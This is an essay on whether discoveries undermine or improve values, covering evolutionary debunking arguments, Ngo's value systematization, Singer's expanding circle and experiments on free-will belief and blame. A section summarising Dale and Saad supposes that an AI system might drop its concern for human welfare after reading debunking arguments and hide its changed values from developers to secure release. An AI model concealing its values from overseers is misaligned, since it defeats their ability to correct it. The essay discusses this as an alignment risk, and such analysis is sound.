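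*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) sets out the evolutionary version of this view in two premises. The causal premise is that we believe a moral claim because it seems right to us, and it seems right because of our evolutionary history. The epistemic premise is that evolution does not track moral truth. If both are true, we are not justified in believing the claim.

In 2006 Sharon Street applied this reasoning to all human values. She argued that natural selection had shaped them to a large extent, and that we have no reason to think that knowing moral truths helped anyone leave more descendants. She concluded that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the values that selection favoured were also the true ones. Joyce argued the same year that people have an innate moral capacity because it helped their ancestors cooperate. If that explains people's moral beliefs, we don't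 need moral truths to explain them, and Joyce concluded that the beliefs lose their justification.

Some critics dispute the causal premise. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the evolutionary histories that Street and Joyce rely on. FitzPatrick (2017), in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, argues that an explanation of people's moral beliefs also has to consider their reasons. Evolution may have given people the ability to think about right and wrong, but a woman may oppose slavery because she has understood what is wrong with it. Kahane makes a related point about Einstein, who might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician. That has no bearing on whether relativity is true, because he had good reasons for believing it.

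Derek Parfit thought that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude usually leaves open whether the attitude is justified. For example, many people would rather face a great agony in the distant future than a weaker pain soon, and evolution can explain why. For Parfit, this shows only that we can't defend the preference by pointing out that it is widely shared. Kahane replies that some moral beliefs have no support except that they seem right. If we learn that such a belief would seem right to us even if it were false, it loses that support.

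Many philosophers use debunking only against particular values. Most people think it is worse to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others than to divert the trolley so that it kills him. Greene suggests that our ancestors evolved a strong reaction against violence at close range, but that indirect ways of killing are too recent to trigger it. Peter Singer concludes that the difference between pushing the man and diverting the trolley doesn't matter morally, which suits his utilitarian view that we should do whatever leads to the most well-being. He and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have also argued that evolutionary explanations undercut egoism but not equal concern for everyone.

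Kahane objects that this argument undermines more than Singer wants it to. If evolution is a poor guide to whether pushing is worse than diverting, it should be an equally poor guide to whether pain is bad, and Singer's own view depends on pain being bad. Equal concern for everyone may be undermined too, since *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas 2020) offers a possible debunking explanation of it. Dale and Saad point out that when an argument would undermine so many beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than the beliefs. But someone who rejects the sweeping argument because its epistemic premise is false can't use the same premise against the values she dislikes.

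Street rejected the assumption that moral truths are independent of people's attitudes, rather than concluding that people should give up their values. If moral truths depend on those attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do, there is no coincidence to explain. Kahane agrees that debunking arguments work only against people who think their values can be right or wrong independently of anyone's attitudes. For example, a man who learns that a pill made him love olives has no reason to stop eating them, because his love of olives is not a claim that could be false.

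Debunking threatens some values more than others. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis imagined a generation that has the power to shape the values of everyone after it and regards all values as mere facts of nature. He expected these people to end up pursuing their own pleasure. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the argument, people act honourably partly because they think they ought to, so someone who stops believing in any "ought" may stop acting honourably, but nobody needs that belief in order to want pleasure. Carlsmith finds much of Lewis's reasoning sloppy, and he considers people who stay committed to honour while regarding it as only a preference.

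### Do people find such explanations debunking?

Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo ran five experiments to find out whether people lose confidence in a belief when they learn where it came from (*When and why people think beliefs are "debunked" by scientific explanations*). In the first, 173 American adults read about Michael, who has a brain scan while he tells a researcher one of six beliefs. The two moral beliefs were that killing an innocent person is wrong and that killing animals for food is wrong.

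All participants read that a certain region of Michael's brain became active as he spoke. One group also read that activity there usually occurs with true beliefs, and another that it usually occurs with false ones. The remaining participants read only that it occurs with beliefs on that subject, such as morality. All participants then rated how this information should affect Michael's confidence, from −3 (much more confident that the belief is false) to 3 (much more confident that it is true).

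Participants thought that Michael should become more confident if the region was reliable and less confident if it was unreliable. Those who had learned nothing about its reliability also thought he should become more confident. In later experiments, people took an explanation as support for a belief when it described a brain mechanism working normally, but not when it described one working abnormally. By "normally" they seemed to mean that the mechanism was doing what it had evolved to do, not that it was common. Genetic explanations had similar effects.

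This is nearly the reverse of Street's argument. She finds moral beliefs suspect because they come from capacities that work as evolution shaped them, whereas the participants found this reassuring. If the participants are typical, most people who read an evolutionary account of morality should keep their convictions or hold them more firmly. The first experiment supports this prediction only indirectly, because participants judged what a fictional man ought to believe, and nobody told them why evolution might favour false moral beliefs.

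In the fifth experiment, people were more sceptical of an explanation of their own beliefs if it appealed to a malfunction, and less sceptical of an explanation of opposing beliefs if it did. A debunking argument may therefore be most persuasive against values that the listener already rejects.

### How an AI system might respond

Dale and Saad ask what debunking arguments would mean for *alignment*, the task of making AI systems act on the right values. They reason about what could go wrong, without reporting experiments. They think even an unsound debunking argument could cause trouble, because an AI system might accept it and change its values.

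A system that never encountered a debunking argument in training might behave well until, after its release, it reads Street and Joyce online and concludes that its concern for human welfare is an evolutionary accident it picked up from people. Developers could try to prevent this by removing such arguments from the training data, but Dale and Saad doubt that this would work. The arguments' premises are scattered throughout any large body of text, and a system that couldn't reason about where beliefs come from would probably reason badly about other things too. A clever system might also notice the gap, infer that its developers hid the arguments because they would justify a change in its values, and change its values for that reason.

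Dale and Saad expect that training a highly capable system to ignore all debunking arguments would also fail. They expect that a system that accepted all of them would soon lose the values its developers wanted. Developers could instead teach a system to accept some of these arguments and reject others. But if the system thought that revealing its new values would prevent its release, it would have a reason to hide them. Dale and Saad compare such a system to a child in a strict religious home who has doubts and puts off thinking about them until she has left. A system could also draw the wrong lesson from good examples. If it learned to discount prejudice against other species because that prejudice comes from tribal feeling, it might also discount the importance of friends and family, which has the same source.

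These dangers depend on whether the system treats its values as beliefs that could turn out to be unjustified. Bostrom's machine that counts grains of sand need not think counting sand is right, so it could go on counting even if it learned that a careless programmer had given it this goal. A system that learned to reason about ethics from human writing might be more like a person who thinks her moral beliefs are true. Developers may want a system to reason carefully about ethics, but the same ability would let it follow Street's argument and perhaps accept it.

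## The view that discoveries improve values

A system that follows moral arguments wherever they lead could lose bad values as well as good ones. In *Science-informed normativity*, Ngo suggests that most moral progress happens because science improves people's ontologies, meaning their ideas about what exists. People once blamed diseases on curses, later on bad air, and now on bacteria. A farmer who thinks a curse killed his cow may want to punish the neighbour he believes cast it, but if he learns that bacteria killed the cow, he no longer has a reason to punish anyone.

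Ngo defines moral progress as any reasonable way of restating old values in a better ontology. This definition allows any outcome on his spectrum from agreement to drifting apart. People with different values might come to agree because they had been valuing different aspects of the same thing. People with similar values might drift apart because small differences in where they start, or in how they restate their values, have large effects. Ngo calls agreement the moral realist end of the spectrum and drifting apart the anti-realist end. Philosophers normally use these terms for positions on whether there are moral facts, which is much harder to test.

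### Values that converge and values that diverge

Ngo's example of convergence involves an egoist, who cares only about his own pleasure, and a utilitarian, who cares equally about everyone's. Both come to accept Parfit's view that personal identity is a matter of degree. On this view, a person's survival consists of links such as memory and character, which can be stronger or weaker. The utilitarian barely has to restate her values, because she never cared whose pleasure it was. The egoist cared about his one future self, and he now believes there is no such thing. Ngo thinks a reasonable egoist would begin to care somewhat about anyone who is partly him.

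Suppose someone makes an imperfect copy of the egoist that shares 40% of his memories and character. The egoist can either have 10 units of pleasure himself or give the copy 30. Before, he would have counted the copy's pleasure as nothing and kept the 10. Now he counts the copy's 30 units as 12 (0.4 × 30), so he gives them to the copy, as the utilitarian would, though he still gives nothing to strangers.

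However, Parfit's view could also move the egoist away from the utilitarian. At thirty, the egoist shares only some of his memories and character with the man he will be at seventy. He used to give that man's pleasure full weight, as the utilitarian still does. If he now gives it a weight of 0.5, he may take up smoking. This effect would probably matter more in practice, since people grow old but nobody can yet make copies of them.

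To show how values could diverge, Ngo imagines two people who both refuse to coerce others, even when refusing does them great harm. Both come to see their own minds as groups of *subagents*, parts that want different things, such as a career, friends or a clear conscience. One Saturday, each feels so guilty about going to a party that she stays at home to write letters for a charity. One woman decides that only other people can be coerced, and goes on forcing herself. Her friend decides that it is also wrong for one part of her mind to coerce the others, and gives in to guilt less often. She may then make fewer sacrifices for others, so a disagreement about the mind can change how she treats people. Ngo thinks neither view is the only reasonable one.

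Ngo has defended the anti-realist end, but functional decision theory moved him toward the realist end. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. For example, two selfish robots run the same program, and each can either take £1 for itself or give the other £3. A robot that considers only its own act takes the £1, because it will be £1 richer whatever the other does. But if it realises that the other robot will choose as it does, it compares £1 each with £3 each, and gives. Understanding its situation better makes the selfish robot act like a generous one, but doesn't change its final values. It would still take the £1 if its partner were a person whose choice did not depend on its own.

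### Value systematization

In the cases of the egoist and the two women, a discovery forces people to restate a value. Ngo's later essay, *Value systematization*, describes how a mind might revise its values without being forced to. Utilitarians came to see honesty and fairness as ways of promoting welfare, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Someone who systematizes her values has to balance simplicity against keeping the values she already has, just as a scientist has to balance a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. Ngo calls keeping one's existing values *conservatism*.

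Utilitarians put simplicity first and accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant. Other people systematize their values less. A woman who is angry about a polluted river and a cleared forest may come to think of herself as an environmentalist, and a boy who loves winning games may grow up to want great achievements. People seldom try to reduce their tastes in food to a principle, so the urge to systematize may be mostly confined to morality.

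One critic of the essay asked why a mind would replace its values with the rule that summarises them. Suppose a woman loves Alice and Bob and finds that the best way to help them is to improve the whole economy. Helping everyone is now a useful rule, but she should treat it as a tool and check from time to time that it still helps Alice and Bob. If she comes to care about the economy for its own sake, the critic thinks, she has forgotten why she adopted the rule, which an ideal agent would not do.

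Ngo agrees that forgetting is probably part of what happens in people, but he thinks the main reason is that the old values are too vague to keep as they are. Someone who believes in never lying and never hurting anyone has no procedure for cases where she must do one or the other, and she may not know exactly what counts as a lie. A capable mind would notice this and try to fix it.

This explains why a mind would want clearer values, but not why it would want simpler ones. Suppose a woman decides that she may lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. She has settled that case by adding an exception to her rule against lying, which makes her values clearer but more complicated. Systematizing their values can also make people worse by their own earlier standards, as happened to the loyal man who deserted his friend.

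### The expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) gave an older version of this view, in which values improve mainly through reasoning. He compared reasoning to an escalator whose top is out of sight. The people who first counted by cutting notches in sticks did not know this would lead to square roots and calculus, and he thinks the people who first gave reasons for their conduct similarly did not know where that would lead.

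Singer imagines a woman who takes other people's nuts but won't let anyone take hers. When her tribe asks why, she can't just say that it benefits her, because nobody else would accept that. She might say that she deserves more because she is a great warrior, but then she has to allow the same to any equally great warrior. People who reason this way will eventually notice that "it benefits my tribe" is the same kind of excuse as "it benefits me". Singer thinks this is why moral concern has spread from the family and tribe to the nation and then to all human beings, and why it should go on to include animals that can feel.

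The historical record partly fits this view. Plato told the Greeks not to enslave one another, but he let them enslave foreigners. In many parts of Europe, foreigners could not inherit property. The French revolutionaries abolished this rule in 1790 because it violated human brotherhood. Napoleon's legal code soon restored it for people whose countries did not treat the French equally, and France dropped that restriction in 1819. England did not abolish its rule until 1870.

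Singer also quotes Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of American racism, which comes closest to Ngo's claim about science. Myrdal thought that public discussion forced people to defend their prejudices, and that better science and wider education left them with fewer false beliefs to use in that defense.

In a 2011 afterword, Singer discusses evidence that people reason less than this account requires. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemned the siblings, and continued to do so after they ran out of reasons. Haidt concluded that moral reasoning mostly justifies judgements that people have already made. Paul Bloom, another psychologist, thinks reason plays a larger part. He points out that by three months of age, babies prefer faces of the race they know best,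 yet many adults reject racial discrimination. Something has to overcome the early preference, but protest and legislation may have done as much as argument.

In the afterword, Singer also withdraws the claim that reason alone leads from the fact that a person's interests are one set among many to the value judgement that they matter no more than anyone else's. He had doubted that there were objective moral truths, and without them an egoist could accept the fact and reject the judgement. By 2011 he was more open to objective moral truths, which would give the egoist a reason to accept the judgement too.

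### Gillis on fixed goals

The writer William Gillis thinks that a mind that learns enough cannot keep a narrow goal. In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, he accepts that a mind with almost any goal could exist, but doubts that many of these minds would be stable. He thinks most people survive large changes in their picture of the world because they have no single, fixed utility function. A man who learns something shocking thinks about it over his morning coffee, when he is hungry, and while imagining what a friend would say, and he wants slightly different things each time. Some of these versions of him cope better than others, and they gradually merge into a person with slightly different values.

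Gillis then argues that if this is the only way to survive an ontological crisis, every mind capable of radical scientific inquiry must be open to changing its values. An AI system would need such inquiry to understand people well enough to defeat them. So a system that wanted only to make paperclips would either lose interest in paperclips or remain too limited to take over the world.

The argument depends on that "if", and de Blanc's heating robot is a counterexample because it translated its goal and went on heating the room. A goal about paperclips should be fairly easy to translate too, since paperclips still exist when we describe them as arrangements of atoms. Gillis gave protein folding as an example of the pioneering science he had in mind, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins without any crisis over its goal. At least some scientific breakthroughs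 therefore don't require values that can drift.

Even if Gillis is right, his argument predicts only that values will change, not that they will improve. He admits that a paperclip maximiser might drift to some stranger goal and then destroy us in pursuit of it.

### Who decides what counts as an improvement?

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the writer Gwern objects to Singer that people may call a change in values an improvement only because they hold the values that won. Herodotus tells of a messenger who met the god Pan on the road and heard him complain that the city was neglecting him. The city's leaders took the complaint seriously and made amends. Hardly anyone now thinks we owe Pan anything, and people think we owe our dead ancestors much less than people once thought. Believers in moral progress rarely count these losses, because they think Pan never existed. Gwern concludes that they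 call it progress when the circle of moral concern grows and ignore the cases where it shrinks. Attitudes to abortion and infanticide have gone back and forth over the centuries, so the apparent trend might be a random walk.

Defenders of progress can accept that the circle of moral concern should sometimes shrink. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* points out that the circle can wrongly include things that have no welfare, and that much progress consists of giving more weight to people already inside it, such as women. But this answer relies on modern beliefs about what has welfare.

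C. S. Lewis, in a remark that Gwern quotes, said that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, and that this was no moral advance, just as a man isn't humane for setting no mousetraps in a house that he thinks has no mice. Lewis is right that the value stayed the same, but conduct improved by the standard people already held. A judge who hanged people as witches wanted to punish the guilty and spare the innocent. If he had learned that there were no witches, he would have had to admit that he had hanged innocent people.

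This suggests asking whether the earlier person would approve of the change if she knew what the later person knows, a test that doesn't favour whichever values won. The judge would approve, but the loyal man who came to desert his friend might not. Ngo doubts that such questions always have an answer. In *Arguments for moral indefinability*, he argues that there is no single correct version of what a person would think after learning and reflecting more, and that different versions could end up with very different moral beliefs. He also sees no clear line between moral progress and values drifting at random. The test therefore works well for plain mistakes, such as those about witches, but less well when the discovery changes what a person is.

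Ngo acknowledges a further difficulty with his own account. It needs a rule for which translations are reasonable, because someone could always keep acting as if the old ontology were true. Most people would think it irrational to stop believing in souls and still value people's souls. But ideas about rationality also change as ontologies improve, so Ngo asks whether those ideas would converge. He is more hopeful about this than about morality, partly because others can exploit some irrational agents. For instance, a man who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and another 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. He spends £1.20 and is certain to get back only £1.

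Arguments like this rule out some inconsistent agents, but many consistent ones remain. Nobody could exploit either of the women who disagreed about inner coercion simply because of how she answered, or the gallery robot for matching P with the Original instead of Q. A rule for reasonable translation would have to determine which of these answers to accept, and nobody has found a rule that does.

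### AI systems that begin with different goals

If the convergent end of Ngo's spectrum is right, AI systems with different goals should make more similar choices as they learn. Some mistakes in their initial goals would then be tolerable, provided that people would like the goals the systems converged on. If the divergent end is right, small mistakes would grow, and testing a system before it learned something important would be a poor guide to its goals afterwards.

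Ngo's guesses about how AI values might systematize are closer to divergence, because two systems that share one of their two starting values could end up far apart. A system that values obedience and human morality might come to want whatever people would have wanted under ideal conditions, while one that values obedience and looking trustworthy might come to want high scores in training. But Ngo also expects early systems to be more conservative than people, because they have less need to save space by simplifying, so they may keep a messy collection of values for a long time.

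The answer probably also depends on the goal. A system with the egoist's goal would have to restate it if it came to doubt that it had a single future self. Bostrom's sand-counting machine could learn all of physics, and its goal would still make sense. Researchers could test this by giving several systems different goals, teaching them all the same new facts, and measuring whether their choices became more alike. They would need to check that the systems didn't agree only because they had all learned from the same human books.

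Singer expected rational, social beings to tend toward impartiality, even in a remote galaxy. His argument begins with someone who has to justify her conduct to her neighbours, so it may not apply to an AI system powerful enough to ignore everyone. AI systems that depended on one another would have to justify their conduct to one another, but they might exclude people from their impartial concern, as Plato excluded foreigners.

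## Does brain science make people less willing to blame?

Psychologists have tested the three views most thoroughly on blame. If people blame wrongdoers only because they think wrongdoers act freely, as Greene and Cohen argued, then evidence against free will should make people more lenient. If blame rests on something else, people should keep blaming wrongdoers despite that evidence. The evidence against free will that scientists have cited most often comes from an experiment on finger movements.

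### Libet's experiment

In 1983 the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to watch a spot travel round a clock face and move a finger whenever they felt like it. After each movement, participants reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of brain activity before a voluntary movement. This build-up began about half a second before the finger moved, but participants reported feeling the urge only about a fifth of a second before the movement. Many scientists concluded that the brain decides unconsciously and that people learn of the decision afterwards.

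In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues explained the signal differently. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down at random. They suggested that if someone has agreed to move at some point and has no reason to prefer one moment to another, the movement comes when the drift happens to cross a threshold. Schurger (2018) points out in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* that these fluctuations are correlated over time, so a high level tends to follow another high level.

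The build-up would then be partly a product of the researchers' method, because they line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Suppose a harbourmaster records the height of the water and keeps only the last minute before each wave that comes over the wall. The average of these recordings will slope upward to the top of the wall, even if nothing at the start of each minute made the wave certain.

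The review *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes how Schurger and colleagues tested this. Participants pressed a button at will, but sometimes they had to press it immediately when they heard an unpredictable sound. If the theory was right, people should respond fastest when the drift was already close to the threshold. Brain recordings from before the fast responses did show a slow build-up that began well before the sound, even though participants could not have been preparing for the sound.

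*Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reports that, on this account, the decision to move comes about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they made it. *Probing for intentions* (2025) describes the meaning of the signal as still contested.

If Schurger is right, Libet did not show that people become aware of their decisions late. Moving a finger for no reason is also very different from planning a murder for a week. Neither point affects Greene and Cohen's argument, which needs only the claim that every action has physical causes. What people do after being told that science has refuted free will matters more for the history of values.

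### Free will and cheating

Vohs and Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, were the first to test this. They had 30 students read one of two passages by Francis Crick, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on DNA. One passage claimed that free will is an illusion, and the other discussed consciousness without mentioning free will. The students then did 20 sums on a computer. The experimenter told them that a fault would display each answer unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the sums honestly. Students who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear 14.0 times on average, compared with 9.7 times for the others.

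Doing nothing counted as cheating in this experiment, so the passage may have made students passive rather than dishonest. In a second experiment, with 122 students, cheating required action. Some students spent a minute on each of 15 statements against free will, including one that described people as "biological computers". Others read neutral statements or statements in favour of free will. These students then marked their own answers to 15 test problems, shredded the sheets and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. Those who had read the statements against free will took more money than those who had read other statements, and more than students whose answers the experimenter marked. Vohs and Schooler warned that telling the public there is no free will could undermine moral behaviour.

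Because the students shredded their answers, the researchers knew only how much money each group of two to five people had taken, but the published analysis counted every student as a separate result. It gave a *p-value* below .01 for the overall difference between the five conditions. In a corrected version of the article, Vohs and Schooler give .068. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the statements had no effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant if it is below .05. The difference was still significant in the comparison they had planned, between the students who had read statements against free will and paid themselves and all the other students.

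### Free will and retribution

Vohs and Schooler feared that people would excuse themselves, while Greene hoped that they would excuse others. All three worked on the main test of Greene's idea, *Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2014), which reported four studies.

The researchers first surveyed 244 Americans. People who believed more strongly in free will were more supportive of retribution, but not of punishment meant to benefit society. Each additional standard deviation of belief in free will was associated with 0.24 standard deviations more support for retribution, or 0.16 after controlling for politics, religion, education, age and gender. Conservative views on social issues predicted support for retribution about twice as well as belief in free will did.

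In the second study, 46 students read one of Crick's passages and then sentenced a man who had beaten someone to death. In the story, he would receive a treatment that almost always works, and both lawyers agreed that further detention would neither stop him from reoffending nor deter anyone else, so the only reason left to imprison him was that he deserved it. Students who had read the passage against free will gave him about five years on average, and the others gave him about ten, an effect size of 0.82.

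Crick tells his readers what to conclude, so the third study used magazine-style articles that never mentioned free will or responsibility. The 88 students read either about brain scans and conscious intention or about nuclear power and headache remedies. Those who read about the brain chose shorter sentences for the same man (an effect size of 0.45) and blamed him less (0.52).

The last study followed students through a ten-week course in neuroscience or geography. Both groups sentenced a criminal on the first and last days, on a scale from 1 (no prison) to 7 (life). The neuroscience students' average fell significantly, from 3.41 to 2.91, while the geography students' average fell from 3.32 to 3.08, which was not significant. But the neuroscience students' average fell only about a quarter of a point more than the geography students' did, and chance could easily produce a gap that size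 (p = .64), so the study doesn't show that neuroscience made the difference.

Neuroscience students who felt they had learned more about the brain became more lenient, but those with higher grades did not. Because students chose their own courses, even a clear difference between the two classes would have been hard to interpret. The second and third studies, which had 134 participants in total, provide better evidence.

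### Attempts to repeat the results

Several teams have repeated the cheating experiments with far more people. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020), ran five studies with up to 982 participants. In three of them, the material arguing against free will did not weaken participants' belief in it. In the largest study, statements against free will weakened that belief slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations on a questionnaire. Participants then marked their own answers to a 15-question test, with a $10 bonus for the ten highest scores. Those who had read the statements against free will claimed 9.88 correct answers on average and the others claimed 10.11, so if there was any difference, the first group cheated less.

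These studies took place online, where people may read less carefully than in a laboratory. An earlier replication had also failed, and *Many Labs 5* (2020) examined whether Crick's difficult prose and an unreliable questionnaire could explain why. It tested 621 people, some with the old materials and some with an easier text and a better questionnaire. Neither version changed people's belief in free will or how much they cheated. FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists three attempts, all failures, though two are from the Many Labs 5 project.

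Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, tested blame and punishment as well as dishonesty. They had 1,080 people online rewrite 15 statements in their own words. Those given statements against free will then agreed less with "I have free will", averaging 67 out of 100, compared with 83 among the others. Some participants could then steal up to a dollar from a stranger. Others learned that one person had stolen 80 cents from another, and either said how much they blamed the thief or decided how much money to take from the thief as punishment. The statements made no significant difference to stealing, blame or punishment.

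*No Differential Effects of Neural and Psychological Explanations of Psychopathy* (2018) tested whether people excuse themselves when the science is about them personally. Researchers gave 760 people invented results, supposedly based on their Facebook likes, about how much anxiety they feel when they behave badly. Some participants read that this "moral alarm" was a feature of their brain and others that it was a feature of their mind. The brain explanation had no detectable effect on moral behaviour, but the test was weak because the two texts differed by only a few words.

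### A meta-analysis of 145 experiments

In 2022 a group that included Schooler combined the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in which researchers had tried to change people's belief in free will. Including unpublished experiments matters because journals are more likely to publish positive results, so an average of published experiments alone can overstate an effect.

The table shows the average effects of material that argues against free will. A negative number means less belief or less punishment. Not every experiment measured every outcome.

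| Outcome | Experiments | Effect size (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | Published only | Unpublished only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 | −0.51 | −0.23 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Antisocial behaviour and attitudes | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
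| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | −0.23 | −0.10 |

Short texts meant to weaken people's belief in free will did so, but only slightly. They also weakened the belief that mind and body are separate by about as much, which their writers did not intend. A short text can therefore make people slightly more likely to think of the mind as the brain rather than a soul.

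The effect on antisocial behaviour looks real until we compare small experiments with large ones. With 15 people in each group, a difference has to reach an effect size of about 0.75 before it counts as significant. With 491 in each group, 0.13 is enough. If researchers publish mainly significant results, small experiments will seem to show large effects even when there is no effect at all. That was the pattern here. When the group corrected for it, the estimates for antisocial behaviour, cheating, conformity and punishment all fell to zero. (The corrections for the last three are unreliable, because they rest on so few experiments.)

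The group also examined the p-values of 49 experiments that had found a significant effect on some attitude, behaviour or mental process, from gratitude to aggression. If such effects are real, very low p-values should be much more common than values just under .05, but the two were almost equally common. The main analysis found weak evidence that at least one of the effects was real, but that evidence depended on one experiment with an especially low p-value.

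For punishment, the uncorrected estimate of −0.15 equals about a quarter of a step on Shariff and colleagues' seven-step scale. The interval includes effects ranging from moderately more lenient to slightly harsher punishment. Reading arguments against free will may make people a little less punitive, but the evidence is too weak to show that it does. An effect as large as the 0.82 in their second study now looks very unlikely.

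### Why belief can move while conduct does not

The changes in belief may be too small and too brief to have a detectable effect on punishment. Belief in free will fell by 0.38 standard deviations when researchers measured it straight after the reading, and by 0.21 when participants did another task first. If the correlation of 0.24 in the 2014 survey were entirely causal, lowering belief by 0.29 standard deviations would lower support for retribution by about 0.07 standard deviations (0.29 × 0.24). An experiment would need roughly 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that, and the average experiment in the meta-analysis had about 90. The null results are therefore good evidence that a short text has little effect on punishment, but weak evidence about people who have been convinced for years that nobody has free will.

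Another explanation, from Monroe and colleagues, is that blame never depended on the belief challenged in the texts. When researchers ask people what free will means, most describe being able to choose without much coercion, and they seldom mention a choice that nothing caused. If people require only that ability of a wrongdoer, they can accept that his brain caused the crime and still blame him.

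To test this, Monroe and colleagues approached 275 people on a public beach in Rhode Island. Most read one of six arguments against free will, including Crick's passage and a story about a supercomputer. They then judged someone who had done something wrong. None of the arguments affected how much people blamed him. Across all conditions, 92% of people said the wrongdoer was certainly capable of choosing, and 78% said he certainly had free will.

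In another study, 191 students watched a video of a woman who ends up with $10 of another participant's money. In one version she chooses how much to take, and in the other the amount is set by rolling a die. Students blamed her far more when she had chosen the amount, and took more money from her as punishment. Rewriting statements against free will beforehand made no significant difference.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because almost any theory of blame predicts that people will blame someone less if a die decided the theft. Greene and Cohen could add that people on a beach don't absorb an argument in two minutes, and that anyone who really took it in would stop seeing the wrongdoer as able to choose. But the studies put the burden of proof on Greene and Cohen, because their argument assumes that people require an uncaused choice before they blame someone, and few people say this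 when researchers ask them directly.

If Monroe and colleagues are right, people keep blaming each other after learning about brain science because it doesn't rule out anything that blame refers to. They therefore wouldn't have to translate blame into new terms, though Ruthenis's theory might suggest that they do.

### Judges and a psychopathic offender

Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) sent 181 US state trial judges a hypothetical case, based on a real one, about a violent offender whom an expert had diagnosed as a psychopath. Some of the judges also read expert evidence about a biological cause of his condition. Those judges sentenced him to 12.83 years on average, compared with 13.93 years for the others.

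The biological evidence reduced the sentence by about 8%. It also raised the share of judges who mentioned any mitigating factor from about 30% to 48%. Most judges still listed reasons to be severe, and some saw an incurable offender as a continuing danger. Cheung and Heine found the same conflict in their story about Patrick, though here the result slightly favoured the offender, as attribution theory would predict.

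The judges learned that this man's brain had failed to develop normally, which many of them would already have accepted as a partial excuse. They did not read that all brains work by physical causes. When other researchers gave professional judges a text against free will in general, the judges believed in free will less but did not change their judgements. In their judgements, then, judges seem to respond to evidence that a defendant differs from other people, but not to arguments that apply to everyone.

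### Adolescent brains in court

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that states may not execute anyone for a crime committed before age 18. Christopher Simmons planned and carried out a murder at 17. At his trial, the prosecutor told the jury that his age should frighten them more, not make them merciful. On appeal, medical and psychological associations told the court that the parts of the brain involved in self-control keep developing throughout adolescence.

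Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, said that young people are more reckless than adults, give in more easily to pressure and have characters that are still forming. He cited psychologists and appealed to what any parent knows, but did not mention brain scans. He also gave weight to the 30 states that already forbade such executions. Justice Scalia objected in his dissent that the American Psychological Association had once told the court that adolescents were mature enough to decide on an abortion without their parents.

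The idea that the young deserve less punishment is much older than brain imaging. In 1988, years before researchers began to scan adolescents' brains in large numbers, the court stopped Oklahoma from executing a man for a murder he committed at 15. A year later it allowed executions for murders committed at 16 or 17, a decision that *Roper* reversed. Brain science may have helped persuade a justice between those two rulings, but changes in state laws may have helped too.

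The court later relied on the science more openly. In *Graham v. Florida* (2010), which ended life sentences without parole for young offenders who had not killed anyone, Kennedy wrote that brain research continued to show fundamental differences between young people and adults. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the court forbade states to make such sentences automatic for young murderers. In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), it declined to go further, ruling that a judge can impose the sentence without finding that the offender is beyond reform. By then several justices had been replaced, but no new research had shown that adolescents' brains mature earlier than scientists had thought.

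The science probably had the most influence in Massachusetts. In *Commonwealth v. Mattis* (2024), the state's highest court ended life without parole for people who were 18, 19 or 20 at the time of the crime, and relied heavily on research about how the brain develops after 18. The judges could rely less on tradition, because the law had long treated people of that age as adults. But because the brain matures gradually, the judges still had to decide how much immaturity was enough to rule out the sentence.

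None of these rulings moved the law away from retribution. Kennedy argued in *Roper* that death is too severe a retribution for someone who is less to blame, which assumes that adults can deserve it. The law already treated some people as less blameworthy, and the courts used brain science to decide who belongs in that group.

### Greene and Cohen's prediction now

After more than twenty years, there is little sign that Greene and Cohen's prediction is coming true. In the American surveys about alcohol use disorder, moral condemnation rose along with belief in genetic causes. The experiments that seemed to confirm the prediction were small, and larger ones have mostly failed to find the effect. Where courts have become more lenient, they have done so because an offender or class of offenders had less control than other people, and Morse's account of the law allows leniency for that reason.

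Greene and Cohen can fairly reply that a page by Crick is a poor substitute for the brain films they imagined, so their premise about detail remains open. The evidence counts more strongly against their premise that people think only an uncaused choice deserves punishment. That premise is about what people already think, and the beachgoers in Rhode Island kept blaming the wrongdoer whichever argument they read.

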